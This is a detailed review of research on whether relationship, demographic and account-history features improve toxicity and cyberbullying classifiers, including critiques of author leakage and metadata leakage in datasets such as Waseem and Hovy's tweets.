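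Crowdworkers labelled 5,537 tweets that an existing classifier had flagged as aggressive. Three workers judged each tweet after seeing the whole thread and up to 15 recent tweets in which the author mentioned other people in the thread. By majority vote, about three quarters of the tweets contained aggressive language, but only 21.5 percent of those were meant to harm the target. The rest included a lot of friendly swearing.

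The mention counts separated the harmful tweets from the others fairly well. Authors of harmful tweets had mentioned their targets more often than other authors had, while the targets had mentioned them much less. This makes intuitive sense because harassment is mostly one-sided, unlike banter. Harm was also less likely between users who tweeted about similar things.

Ziems and colleagues then trained logistic regressions to detect each property of a tweet separately. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The social features here include facts about the two accounts and counts from the thread, such as the number of replies and aggressive messages.

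| Property to detect | Text | Social features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive language | 83.5 | 62.3 | 84.1 |
| Harmful intent | 46.7 | 45.7 | 53.8 |
| Repeated aggression | 9.4 | 24.7 | 28.7 |
| Target more powerful | 47.0 | 77.9 | 73.9 |
| Author more powerful | 2.2 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

The social features barely improved the detection of aggressive language but added 7 points to the detection of harmful intent. This would make sense if the words show how rude a message is and the relationship helps show whether the author means it. Tahmasbi and Rastegari (2018), in *A Socio-contextual Approach in Automated Detection of Cyberbullying*, also emphasize the network position of the people involved, because they found that bullying tweets need not contain negative words.

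It is unclear how much of the 7 points comes from the relationship. The social features alone scored 45.7 on harmful intent with the thread counts and 38.7 without them, and Ziems and colleagues did not test text and relationship features together without the thread. The labels also overlap with the inputs. The workers' instructions defined a harmful tweet partly by the target not responding agreeably, as to a joke, so a count of friendly exchanges comes close to measuring the definition. Even with all the features, precision on harmful intent was 55 percent, and the researchers did not consider their classifiers ready for real use.

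### Telling a language model who is talking

A prompt can describe the relationship to a language model in plain words. An early format for this, from *COBRA Frames* (2023), describes each statement's situation and the identities or social roles of the speaker and listener, such as "a teacher". Later tests of whether models make good use of such descriptions had discouraging results.

For *Words Like Knives*, GPT-4 wrote 5,772 conversations between friends, relatives and romantic partners, most of them with some conflict. It also wrote two backstories for each conversation, one that put a chosen character in a good light and one in a bad light. The researchers then had 91 people rate 120 of the conversations, with each person seeing only good or only bad backstories. A bad backstory made people rate the character as a more problematic communicator overall, by 0.55 standard deviations. It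 shifted ratings of single messages less, by 0.23 standard deviations.

Three models rated the same messages on a four-point scale, first alone, then with the conversation, and then with the backstory as well. The conversation helped all three. Adding a good backstory did not significantly improve any of them. With a bad backstory, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 43.0 to 45.6, but Llama 4's fell from 52.8 to 37.4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 45.3 to 37.4.

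The researchers suggest that these two models may have treated the bad backstories as excuses for harmful remarks. But their error analysis suggests the opposite, since both models rated messages after a bad backstory as more problematic than people did. The models seem to have rated ordinary remarks as unpleasant because the character making them was unpleasant. A moderation system with this fault would flag harmless messages from anyone whose relationship with the recipient looked troubled.

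*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) kept the jokes the same and changed the relationship between speaker and listener. Five models wrote the listener's reaction, and GPT-4o scored from 1 to 5 how well the listener received the joke. Scores were highest between friends and lowest when an employee told the joke to a boss. For jokes that a member of a privileged group told to a member of a marginalised one, the gap between these two relationships was 0.6 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. Describing the two as friends raised scores by only 0.2 to 0.5 points compared with a prompt that named no relationship.

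The direction of the effect matches the judgements that Jurgens and colleagues collected, in which people often found blunt remarks to a person of higher status inappropriate. Its size is uncertain because no real listener rated the jokes. *Examining the Role of Relationship Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) covers the related task of writing comments rather than judging them, and reports that a model's output was closest to human comments when the prompt gave no social context.

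The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The conversations in *Words Like Knives* were also simulated, with much richer backstories than a platform would have. But so far the evidence that relationship features help comes from models that learned from labelled data how much weight to give them. A language model that receives the relationship in its prompt has to estimate that weight instead, and at least two of the three models in *Words Like Knives* estimated it badly.

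### Abuse between people who know each other

People are also abused by friends, partners and classmates, and a classifier that lowers its scores for close ties may miss this abuse. Such abuse is common. Pew Research Center's *Nearly half of those who have been harassed online know their harasser* describes an older US survey in which 26 percent of people who had been harassed online said that an acquaintance was behind the latest incident, 18 percent said a friend, 11 percent a family member and 7 percent a former partner. In England and Wales, 64.7 percent of 10- to 15-year-olds who had experienced online bullying behaviour said that it came from someone at their school, according to figures the Office for National Statistics published in March 2024.

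For *Toxic Ties* (2016), the sociologists Diane Felmlee and Robert Faris used a 2011 survey of nearly 800 students at a school near New York City to map friendships, dating relationships and online attacks, according to the American Sociological Association's *Youth Cyberbullying Among Current or Former Friends and Dating Partners*. Cyber aggression was 4.3 times as common between friends as between friends of friends. In the paper's statistical model, a dating tie raised the odds of an attack about sevenfold. VICE quotes this figure in *Teen Sweethearts and BFFs Are Terrorizing Each Other Online, Study Reveals*. The researchers suggest competition, revenge and romantic rivalry as motives.

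Fallings-out explain only some of this. Penn State reports that a later study of student bullying found more aggression between closely linked classmates even when the friendship lasted through the school year, and that the extra time friends spend together did not account for it. In *With Friends Like These*, Faris, Felmlee and McMillan argue that teenagers who want status have reason to attack their own friends and their friends' friends, because status depends on friendships.

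These findings can be consistent with the Twitter data, in which mutual followers had the lowest share of toxic tweets, because the school studies count attacks per pair of people and the Twitter study counts toxic messages per message sent. Suppose two friends exchange 1,000 messages a month, of which 1 percent are abusive, while two strangers exchange 2 messages, of which 20 percent are. The friends then send 10 abusive messages and the strangers 0.4 on average, even though each message between the friends is less likely to be abusive.

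A relationship feature lowers the scores of messages between friends because a smaller share of them is toxic. This can leave people who are bullied by friends less protected, even when overall recall improves. For example, if 80 toxic messages are between strangers and 20 are between friends, a text classifier that catches 70 percent of each group catches 70 messages. If the relationship feature raises recall to 85 percent between strangers and lowers it to 40 percent between friends, the classifier catches 76 messages in total, but only 8 of those between friends, down from 14.

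The invented 20 percent is not too high. About a quarter of the toxic tweets that Radfar and colleagues collected passed between mutual followers, if the shares among the labelled tweets hold for the whole collection. The researchers report that the improvement persisted within each relationship type but give no figures. Anyone who tests a relationship feature should publish recall for close ties separately.

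A classifier could instead measure how strong a tie is, not just whether it exists, which Radfar and colleagues name as future work. Strength alone would probably not be enough, since the school studies found the most aggression in the closest ties. How evenly the two people address each other looks more promising, because Ziems and colleagues found one-sided mentions in harmful cases. A sudden change in that balance could also show that a friendship has soured. But frequency and balance alone would make some harmful relationships look close and healthy. A victim who stays in the group may keep answering cheerfully, and someone with a controlling partner may answer every message within a minute.

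Another option is to add the difference in power, which is part of many definitions of bullying. The social features used by Ziems and colleagues worked well when the target was more powerful than the author, with an F1 of 78, because celebrities can be recognised by their follower counts. When the author was more powerful, which is the case that matters for bullying, F1 was at most 17.5. Only about 3 percent of the tweets were in this class, and the annotators hardly agreed on which ones. Power between two classmates depends on factors such as popularity, age and who has allies in the group chat, and account data contains little information about most of these.

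A report from the recipient avoids the guesswork, because the recipient knows both the relationship and the effect of the message. A platform could give a report about a friend's message the same priority as any other report, and stop lowering toxicity scores for messages between two users as soon as either reports or blocks the other. It could also ask the recipient of a borderline message whether it was welcome, which would do little harm if the message was a joke.

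However, people can report harm only after it happens, and many never do. In the English and Welsh survey, 18.1 percent of the children who had experienced online bullying behaviour had told nobody. For *Findings from the consultation with children on cyberbullying*, Janta, Webb and colleagues (2025) surveyed 6,343 people aged 12 to 17 across the EU. The sample was not representative, but 11 percent said they wouldn't tell anyone if they were cyberbullied. Telling a parent is different from reporting someone in an app, but reporting a friend may be harder than reporting a stranger because the two will see each other at school. A platform that treats the absence of a report as consent would therefore be most likely to be wrong about people who are close to their bullies. When Janta and colleagues asked what would make reporting easier, the most common answer, from 45 percent, was "knowing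 something will be done".

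## Does it help to know the author's age, gender or group identity?

An author's age could help a toxicity classifier in three ways. First, it predicts how people write, since a 14-year-old who bullies a classmate probably uses different words from a 50-year-old who harasses a neighbour. Second, it can help the classifier interpret words, because an insult that teenagers use as an affectionate greeting may be a real insult among their parents. Third, it can change how risky a message is. "Do your parents check your phone?" is an ordinary question between classmates, but alarming if a 40-year-old stranger sends it to a 12-year-old.

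Differences in writing style and differences in meaning are hard to tell apart in a trained model, because both appear as words whose weight depends on the author's age group. To judge the risk to a child, the model also needs the recipient's age. If abuse is more common at some ages than at others, age can also raise or lower the scores of a whole group, as the relationship did in the Twitter data. Gender and ethnicity can affect scores in the same ways.

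### Cyberbullying on MySpace and YouTube

Some of the earliest experiments that used information about the author dealt with bullying among young people. In *Cyberbullying Detection* (2012), Dadvar and de Jong used posts from forums on the social network MySpace. Three students labelled 2,200 posts as bullying or not. The researchers gave a standard text classifier the words of each post and measures of its swearing and pronouns. They trained one version on all the posts, one on posts by male authors and one on posts by female authors.

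| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all authors | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Two separate ones, results combined | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Male authors only | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Female authors only | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

For every 100 bullying posts, the single classifier found 15 and wrongly flagged about 33 other posts. Two separate classifiers, one for each gender, found 16 and wrongly flagged about 21. Splitting by gender removed more than a third of the false alarms, but the classifiers still missed 84 of the 100 bullying posts. The combined figures for the two classifiers are approximate because the researchers weighted each result by that gender's share of all posts, not its share of the bullying posts.

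The classifier for female authors found only one in 20 of their bullying posts. The paper doesn't report how many of those posts the single classifier found, so splitting by gender may have made detection worse for female authors. Dadvar and de Jong suggest that the classifier had too few examples of bullying by girls, and that girls swear less and exclude people more.

This experiment tested gender, but not age, as a predictor of how people write, although the researchers planned to split the posts by age group too. Later that year, the conference paper *Improved Cyberbullying Detection Through Personal Profiles* (Dadvar and de Jong, 2012) reported that age-specific features had also improved detection on MySpace, but its summary gives no figures. The summary mentions a funny chat between teenage friends that a program might flag for its foul words. That example has as much to do with friendship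 as with age, and a feature describing the users' relationship might handle it without using anyone's age.

*Improving cyberbullying detection with user context* (2013) added age as an input to a classifier for YouTube comments. A survey by Salawu, He and Lumsden, *Approaches to Automated Detection of Cyberbullying*, reports that the dataset had 4,626 comments and the classifier reached an F1 of 0.64. This score can't be compared with the 0.23 from MySpace because the data differ. The inputs also included the account's activity history, so the score does not show how much age contributed. Dadvar's 2014 doctoral thesis on the whole project, *Experts and Machines United Against Cyberbullying*, also reports better detection after adding personal features such as age and writing style, but does not separate their effects.

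*Experts and Machines Against Bullies*, by Dadvar, Trieschnigg and de Jong, makes the most detailed use of age, though it studies bullies rather than bullying comments. The researchers collected 54,050 comments by 3,825 YouTube users, and annotators labelled 12 percent of the users as bullies. Age, in five bands, was one of 11 features. The researchers included it because both the frequency of bullying and word choice change with age. Twelve cyberbullying experts then rated how informative each feature was and which users were most likely to be bullies. They chose 13- to 16-year-olds as the most likely age group.

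Several experts also thought that some features mattered in combination, so the researchers added one criterion that combined age with swearing and another that combined age with misspellings. These criteria come closest to using age to interpret what someone writes, since the same amount of swearing can count differently at 15 and at 35. But the paper gives no separate result for either criterion.

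The scoring system built on the experts' ratings had an AUC of 0.72, and combining it with a trained classifier raised this to 0.76. A classifier that used only the content of the comments reached 0.57. Most of the improvement comes from the change of method, because the same type of classifier reached only 0.59 when it also received age, activity and some further text features. When Dadvar and colleagues removed features one at a time, the most useful were all text features, namely swear words, the word "you", and the two close together.

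Few other researchers took this approach. Of the 46 studies of cyberbullying detection in a table by Salawu and colleagues, nine used age or gender, and none used the author's race or sexual orientation. Dadvar was the lead author on six of the nine.

### Why gender adds so little

Hate speech researchers have also tested gender. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, published a widely used set of tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither. Unsvåg and Gambäck (2018), in *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection*, report that Waseem and Hovy tested several facts about the tweets' authors alongside the text, and that only gender improved the results. Unsvåg and Gambäck did not find this improvement when they ran their own classifier on the tweets from the dataset that were still online.

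They also used a Portuguese and a German dataset. For each, they trained a logistic regression on the text and then added different facts about the author. The table gives F1 averaged over hateful and harmless tweets.

| Inputs | English (15,727 tweets) | Portuguese (3,059) | German (341) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Text and gender | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Text and numbers of followers and accounts followed | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
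| Text and activity | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Text and profile settings | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| All of these | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Gender helped only in German, where the test set had 103 tweets. The text model had found only one of the 33 hateful tweets, but its average F1 was still 0.65 because harmless tweets make up most of that average. In a test set this small, a handful of changed decisions can move the score by 0.04.

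Using all the features led to a larger gain in English. The classifier found 1,048 of the 1,444 hateful test tweets, up from 623 with the text model, but correctly classified 3,000 harmless tweets, down from 3,111. The figure of 623 is uncertain because it implies a recall of 43 percent, while the paper elsewhere reports 58 percent for the text model. Author leakage may also explain part of the gain, since only 539 accounts had posted the hateful tweets.

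The result for gender is uncertain too, because much of the data was missing. Twitter did not ask users for their gender, so Unsvåg and Gambäck inferred it from names and profile descriptions. They could not determine it for 36 percent of the users in the English dataset and 55 percent in the other two. They conclude that gender is not a useful feature, at least where a platform does not record it.

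Even complete records might not help much. Suppose men and women send the same number of messages, and 5 percent of the men's and 3 percent of the women's are toxic. The odds rule then changes a text model's rating of 50 percent to 56 percent if a man wrote the message and 43 percent if a woman did. A follower tie moved the same message to 73 or 26 percent, so the base rates for men and women would have to differ far more for gender to be as informative.

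Gender could still matter for the meaning of particular messages, though the recipient's gender may be more useful than the author's. Salawu and colleagues describe a 2012 system by Dinakar and colleagues that used more than 200 common-sense statements, such as that girls use lipstick. These let the system flag the question "did you go lipstick shopping with your mum today" as a homophobic taunt when the recipient was a straight boy. If the recipient is a girl, the question is probably small talk, and a single weight for the author's gender can't capture that difference.

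### An adult writing to a child

None of these experiments tests whether a person's age indicates their risk. The closest attempt in the survey is a 2011 proposal by Serra and Venter, which assigns a child a risk level based on age and mobile phone use. The system can then block internet access or alert the parents, but it does not analyse any messages. Salawu and colleagues point out that it could flag a child who spends hours online for schoolwork and miss one who is rarely online but receives abuse there.

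Another study in the survey, by Potha and Maragoudakis, used transcripts of online conversations between sexual predators and their victims to model how the predators' remarks changed over time. Since every conversation involved a predator, such data can't show whether knowing the participants' ages helps to distinguish grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, from an aunt's birthday message or a coach's reminder about training.

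An age gap alone is weak evidence of grooming, because most adults who write to children have ordinary reasons to do so. If one in 1,000 conversations between an adult and a child were grooming, a rule that flagged them all would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000. The classifier would have to use the age gap to interpret the words. A request to keep a conversation secret, for example, could be much stronger evidence of grooming when an adult sends it to a child.

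A proper test would need both harmful and harmless private messages from adults to children, with reliable ages for sender and recipient. Researchers can rarely obtain such messages. Salawu and colleagues also warn that users can easily falsify their age and gender, and an adult who wants to approach children has an obvious motive to do so.

### Telling a language model who is speaking

*COBRA Frames*, by Zhou and colleagues, uses its own format to describe the speaker, listener and situation for about 33,000 statements. One example is "your English is very good", which can be an insult from a white man to a non-white colleague but a compliment from a language teacher to a student. Models given the context explained the harm in a statement better than models without it, especially where the context reversed the statement's meaning.

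The result supports giving a model the whole context, but it doesn't isolate the effect of identity. The teacher in the example differs from the colleague in role and purpose, and knowing the role might be enough. Also, a language model wrote the contexts, so the relevant facts may be more obvious than they are on a real platform.

To isolate the effect of identity, a researcher has to change only the description of the author and keep the words and situation the same. The joke experiment by Kim and colleagues also named the social groups of the speaker and listener. Because it had no human ratings, it can show how models treat different groups but not whether information about identity makes them better at detecting harm.

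No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given a model the same message with different stated ages for the author and compared the scores with human judgements. The human judgements are needed because a model that gives "shut up, you idiot" a higher score from a 15-year-old than from a 45-year-old may have learned something true about how teenagers use the phrase, or may be applying a stereotype. The case for using age therefore still rests mainly on the MySpace and YouTube work, which includes no published figure for age alone.

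### The author's identity and the annotator's

More studies use age, gender and ethnicity to describe annotators than to describe authors. Annotator attributes are meant to show whether a particular reader would find a message offensive, while author attributes are meant to show whether the same message is more harmful from one person than from another. The two are easy to confuse because both are called demographic features.

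In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained models to predict how each annotator had labelled a text, using attributes such as the annotator's age, gender, race, education and political views. On a hate speech dataset, the best model without these attributes had an F1 of 0.608 and the best model with them had 0.725. On a toxicity dataset, F1 rose from 0.543 to 0.645. These gains are far larger than any the Twitter studies found for gender, but the models received no information about the texts' authors.

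The gains may also be inflated by a problem similar to author leakage. Zhang and Çöltekin kept the training and test texts separate, but nearly all the annotators in the hate speech test data also appeared in the training data. A combination of seven attributes may be enough to identify an individual, so the model could partly have learned the habits of particular annotators. An earlier study by Orlikowski and colleagues used one attribute at a time on the same toxicity dataset and found no improvement. Zhang and Çöltekin think the earlier study had too little data per annotator and that combinations of attributes carry more information.

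Annotators' identities also affect any test of author attributes, because the annotators supply the labels. Zhang and Çöltekin cite a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, in which conservative annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If a dataset contains such labels, a classifier given the author's ethnicity can get a higher F1 by reproducing the annotators' bias. The higher score would look like better detection, even though it came from wrongly flagging Black authors more often.

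## Does an author's record help, or does the model only learn to recognise authors?

An account's record is what it has posted, which accounts it follows and how it has used the platform. Unlike age or gender, it describes behaviour, and platforms already have it. Researchers report some large gains from using such records, but many come from a single dataset in which a handful of people wrote nearly all the racist tweets. A model can do well on that dataset just by recognising those people.

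### What past posts and follower networks added

Mishra and colleagues tested their author profiles on 16,202 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled racist, sexist or neither. Each profile uses 200 numbers to describe an author's place in the follower graph. The table gives F1 out of 100, and the average weights each class by its size.

| Inputs | Average | Racist tweets | Sexist tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
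| Text only | 83.8 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| Author profile only | 71.3 | 0.6 | 70.9 |
| Text and author profile | 87.6 | 75.1 | 82.5 |

The text model here is a logistic regression on short sequences of letters. Adding the profile to two neural text models raised their averages by similar amounts. The gain was largest on sexist tweets, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to close connections on Twitter among many of the 527 users who posted them. Some tweets that the profile helped to classify contain no visible sexism, such as one saying only that a woman's response was "pretty terrifying". The researchers suggest that the profile stands in for the wider discussion, which the annotators had taken into account.

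Their follow-up, *Abusive Language Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), built profiles of authors from their language as well as their connections. This raised F1 to 79.5 on racist tweets and 84.4 on sexist tweets, according to *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* (2021). That overview also describes a 2019 study by Del Tredici and colleagues, who gained 5 points on a different Twitter dataset by using a graph of users.

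Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, used authors' other posts instead of their connections. For each labelled tweet, they averaged the numbers that represent the words in the author's latest 20 tweets. They then trained a classifier on this average and the same kind of average for the labelled tweet. On the Waseem and Hovy data, F1 for sexist tweets rose from 70.7 to 81.9. The text-only model missed a sexist tweet in which one prolific author attributed women's lower pay to "supply vs. demand". That author's timeline contained the hashtag "#FeminismIsAwful", and adding the timeline as input raised accuracy on the author's tweets from 53 to 87 percent.

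*Leveraging posts’ and authors’ metadata to spot several forms of abusive comments* (Casavantes, Aragón and colleagues, 2023) reports the broadest test, covering seven Twitter datasets in English and Spanish. The researchers added up to 14 metadata variables to three text models, from simple word counts to BERT. The variables included the account's age, whether Twitter had verified it, the hour of the tweet and its number of retweets. Results improved by up to 6 percent, but the gains are probably somewhat too high. The researchers tested author metadata, post metadata and both together, then compared the best of the three results with the text model alone, which favours metadata. They also don't mention keeping each author's tweets together when they split the data.

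### One account, nearly all the racist tweets

In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, nine users wrote the 1,972 racist tweets and 613 users wrote the 3,383 sexist ones. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that a single account had written 99 percent of the racist tweets and two accounts more than 70 percent of the sexist ones. Waseem and Hovy's collection method may have contributed to this concentration. They first searched Twitter by hand for slurs and heated topics, noticed a few prolific users in the results, and used this sample to guide the full collection.

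An invented example shows how such data can mislead. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 tweets, of which 100 are toxic. One account wrote 80 of the toxic tweets and nothing else, and 20 other accounts wrote one toxic tweet each. If researchers set aside a random fifth of the tweets for testing, the test set will contain about 16 toxic tweets from the prolific account and 4 from the others. A model that has learned only to flag the prolific account then has a precision of 100 percent, a recall of 80 percent and an F1 of 0.89. If the researchers instead keep each author's tweets together when they split the data, and the prolific account falls in the training set, the same model finds none of the toxic test tweets and its F1 is 0.

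Author leakage, in which the model learns to recognise authors, can happen without usernames. A profile that is identical on all of an author's tweets is enough. Even a model that reads only text can recognise an author's favourite hashtags, phrases and topics.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), calculated how well a classifier could score on the Waseem and Hovy data by recognising authors alone. Their hypothetical classifier labels every tweet from one user as racist, every tweet from another as sexist and everything else as harmless. It would reach an F1 of 87, about the same as the best model of Mishra and colleagues.

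Arango and colleagues re-tested two text-only neural classifiers with published F1 scores of 93 and 94. They first corrected errors that had let test data influence the training, which lowered F1 to 73.1 and 79.6. When they also made sure that no author appeared in both the training and test data, and had the classifiers label tweets only as hateful or not, F1 fell to 43.9 and 34.9. One model found 15 percent of the hateful tweets by these unseen authors, and the other found 3.5 percent.

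Some of this drop would occur even if the model did not learn to recognise authors, because training data made up mostly of one person's racism and two people's sexism covers few kinds of hate speech. Arango and colleagues therefore limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets by many other people from a dataset by Davidson and colleagues. On unfamiliar authors, F1 rose to 78.4 and 75.8. These scores may be too high, because all the added tweets were hateful, so a model could do well by recognising which collection a tweet came from. The improvement is more convincing on a third dataset, where F1 on hateful tweets rose from about 21 for both models to 53 and 62, although the new training set was half as large.

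Tests by Wiegand and colleagues, which did not split the data by author, also show how specific the dataset is. It contains many sexist remarks about female football commentators. A text classifier trained on it flagged 70 percent of a random sample of tweets that mentioned football or sport, although at most 5 percent of the sample was abusive. The classifier's F1 was between 53 and 62 on five other datasets, compared with 80.5 on its own dataset. Wiegand and colleagues criticise Mishra and colleagues for evaluating author information only on these data, and expect it to be less predictive where abuse comes from many more people.

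The profile's unexpectedly poor result on racist tweets may fit this criticism. If the profile had identified the one account behind nearly all of them, it should have detected racism almost perfectly by itself, but its F1 was 0.6. Mishra and colleagues mention that some of the racist authors were isolated in the follower graph. If the main one was among them, it had the same all-zero profile as about 400 other authors, so the model couldn't distinguish between them. In that case, the profile added 3 points on racist tweets, where it could not identify the main author, and 10 points on sexist tweets, where it probably could. But close connections between sexist authors would also produce a large gain, so this pattern doesn't show whether the model was only recognising individual authors.

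### The same experiment with authors kept apart

Chaudhry and Lease provide the most direct comparison, because they ran every test twice, once with the data split by tweet, so the same author could appear in both training and test data, and once with it split by author. They used Waseem and Hovy's tweets (only six of the racist ones were still online), Davidson and colleagues' dataset, and Arango and colleagues' mixture of the two. The table gives F1 out of 100 on sexist or hateful tweets.

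| Dataset | Split by | Text only | Text and timeline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Tweet | 70.7 | 81.9 | 11.2 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Author | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
| Davidson | Tweet | 33.6 | 34.1 | 0.5 |
| Davidson | Author | 31.0 | 30.3 | −0.7 |
| Mixture | Tweet | 76.4 | 79.8 | 3.4 |
| Mixture | Author | 68.5 | 69.8 | 1.3 |

On the Waseem and Hovy data, nearly three quarters of the gain from author information disappeared when the test authors were new to the model. The remaining 3 points may reflect something general about how hostile people write, but the paper reports no significance test. The text-only score also fell by almost half, so overlap between training and test authors had inflated the baseline as well as the gain.

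The answer is less clear from the Davidson data. About 28 percent of those tweets came from authors for whom Chaudhry and Lease found five or fewer timeline tweets, so the method had little information about them. It also described each author only crudely, because averaging 20 tweets can hide two hateful ones among 18 about football. Chaudhry and Lease suggest counting an author's earlier hateful tweets in future work, which might do better.

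Unsvåg and Gambäck found that user features improved classification only slightly. They also found no correlation between hateful text and the characteristics of the users who posted it.

### One tweet, three authors

In *Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection*, Mosca, Wich and Groh (2021) built two simple neural networks and examined how they reached their decisions, because a score can't show how a model uses information about an author. The text model received a list of which of 5,000 words a tweet contained. The social model also received a list of which of those words the author had used in any of their tweets in the dataset, and a list of which other authors they were connected to. The researchers trained the models on a random 60 percent of the tweets, tested them on 20 percent, and averaged the results of five such runs.

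| Dataset and class | F1, text model | F1, social model |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, overall | 0.829 | 0.872 |
| Racist | 0.711 | 0.735 |
| Sexist | 0.703 | 0.832 |
| Neither | 0.881 | 0.907 |
| Davidson, overall | 0.876 | 0.886 |
| Hateful | 0.154 | 0.347 |
| Offensive but not hateful | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Neither | 0.809 | 0.815 |

Adding author information more than doubled F1 for hateful tweets on the Davidson data. But Chaudhry and Lease's text-only model reached an F1 of 0.336 on the hateful tweets from this dataset that were still online, so the author information may mostly have made up for a weak text model.

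Both author lists are the same for every tweet by one person, and few people share exactly the same vocabulary. The vocabulary list also includes words from the test tweets, because Mosca and colleagues compiled it before splitting the data. With a random split of tweets, the social model therefore had enough information to recognise authors.

Plots by Mosca and colleagues suggest that the social model learned to recognise authors. In these plots, tweets that a model represents similarly appear close together. The tweets formed a single cloud for the text model, but separate clusters for the part of the social model that processes the author's vocabulary. One cluster contained the racist tweets, and others were purely sexist or purely harmless. The researchers conclude that the model groups users by their behaviour, and they link a similar pattern in the follower data to the tendency of racist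 users to associate with each other. But one account had written nearly all the racist tweets, so the racist cluster was probably mostly one person's tweets.

Mosca and colleagues also estimated Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs according to how much each changes it. In their examples, the author's vocabulary and network sometimes influenced the prediction substantially. The researchers then tested the models on invented tweets. One said that Muslims and their god were the worst, and the text model gave it a 75 percent probability of being racist. When they changed the target to Black people and their slang, the probability fell to 24 percent. The text model had evidently learned to associate racism with words about Islam, the subject of many racist tweets in the training data.

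The social model gave the anti-Black tweet a score of 55 percent, enough to classify it correctly. Mosca and colleagues think this suggests that author information can reduce bias from particular words. That is plausible, because a model with other evidence depends less on any one word. However, they don't say which user's information accompanied the tweet. If it came from a racist user, the model may have scored the tweet higher only because of that user.

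In the last test, the social model received the anti-Muslim tweet as if different people had written it. The model classified the tweet as racist only when the author was a user with other racist tweets, giving it a 64 percent probability of being racist. The probability was 12 percent for a user with sexist tweets and 19 percent for a user with no hateful tweets in the dataset.

Replacing the ordinary user with the racist one multiplied the predicted odds of racism by 7.6. A record of racist posts may well justify that much weight, but this model learned it from only a handful of racist authors. The test also used only one author of each kind, so the 7.6 and the individual percentages might not hold for other people.

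The result for the ordinary user is the most worrying. The text model flagged this tweet with 75 percent confidence, but the social model would let it through from anyone without a racist record. That includes people who post racist abuse for the first time and people who return with a new account after a ban, a group that Chaudhry and Lease call a significant problem on today's platforms. Mosca and colleagues warn of a new kind of bias that discriminates between users based on their past and hinders the detection of hateful content.

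### Signals that arrive too late

Even if no author appears in both the training and test data, a test can give misleading results if the classifier receives information, such as likes and replies, that did not exist when it would have had to decide. Deletions and moderators' ratings are worse inputs because they often result from someone judging the message toxic, so a model can predict the label by copying that earlier judgement.

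Suppose moderators reject 90 of the 100 toxic comments in a dataset and none of the 900 harmless ones. A model that reads only the field "rejected" would have 100 percent precision and 90 percent recall. It would be useless for new comments because the field is still empty for them.

In *Feature Engineering in the Transformer Era* (December 2025), Ding, Wei and colleagues report one of the largest gains from metadata. They trained four models on comments from a set of 40,000, first on text alone and then with eight added fields. Three of the models used simple word statistics, and the fourth was ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT.

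| Model | AUC, text only | AUC, text and eight fields |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.778 | 0.977 |
| Random forest | 0.755 | 0.976 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.785 | 0.980 |
| ALBERT | 0.935 | 0.979 |

The fields were the numbers of "likes", "disagree", "funny", "wow" and "sad" reactions, a comment count, a rating, and the number of people who had annotated the comment for toxicity. Ding and colleagues conclude that social signals let models that need little compute match a language model. But with the added fields, all four models had nearly the same AUC, regardless of how well they had done on the text alone, which suggests that those fields accounted for most of the models' performance.

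At least two of the fields, the rating and the number of annotators, should not have been included. Ding and colleagues name a 2018 Jigsaw competition as their source, but seven of the eight fields appear in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, which describes data from another Jigsaw competition. In that data, according to Hugging Face's technical description, the rating is either "rejected" or "approved", so it records the outcome of moderation. The number of annotators comes from the labelling itself, so a comment on a live site has no such number. If Jigsaw sent suspicious comments to more people, for example, the number would also be a clue to the label.

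Ding and colleagues acknowledge that user reactions are "lagging indicators" and recommend their models for cleaning up existing threads, where readers have already reacted. That would be reasonable for a model that used only the reactions, but it doesn't justify including the rating, since a moderator who has already rejected a comment doesn't need a classifier to find it. The paper gives no results without the rating and the annotator count, so it's unclear how much the reactions contribute.

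The study by Casavantes and colleagues has a milder form of the same flaw. Retweets and favourites accumulate after a tweet is posted, and the researchers retrieved the metadata from Twitter after other teams had published the datasets. An account's follower count may have changed a lot in between, perhaps because of the tweets in the test. A count of past violations could cause the same problem, because a count exported today may include the penalty for the message that the model is supposed to judge.

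### When a record is legitimate evidence

Platforms can still have reason to use what they know about repeat offenders, even when a dataset has leakage. People who have posted hate speech may well do so again, and Chaudhry and Lease argue that this signal is too strong for platforms to ignore. Platforms already suspend accounts for repeated abuse. A classifier on a live site also processes posts from the same authors every day, so recognising them is part of the task, but a strict split by author does not test this.

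How much an author's record helps depends on how much abuse comes from repeat offenders. In the Waseem and Hovy tweets that Chaudhry and Lease could still download, 443 authors had written about 2,800 sexist or racist tweets, or 6 each on average. In the Davidson data, 566 authors had written 1,118 hateful tweets, or 2 each on average. The authors' timelines helped much more with the first dataset. Neither dataset is a random sample, so these averages do not show how concentrated abuse is on Twitter as a whole.

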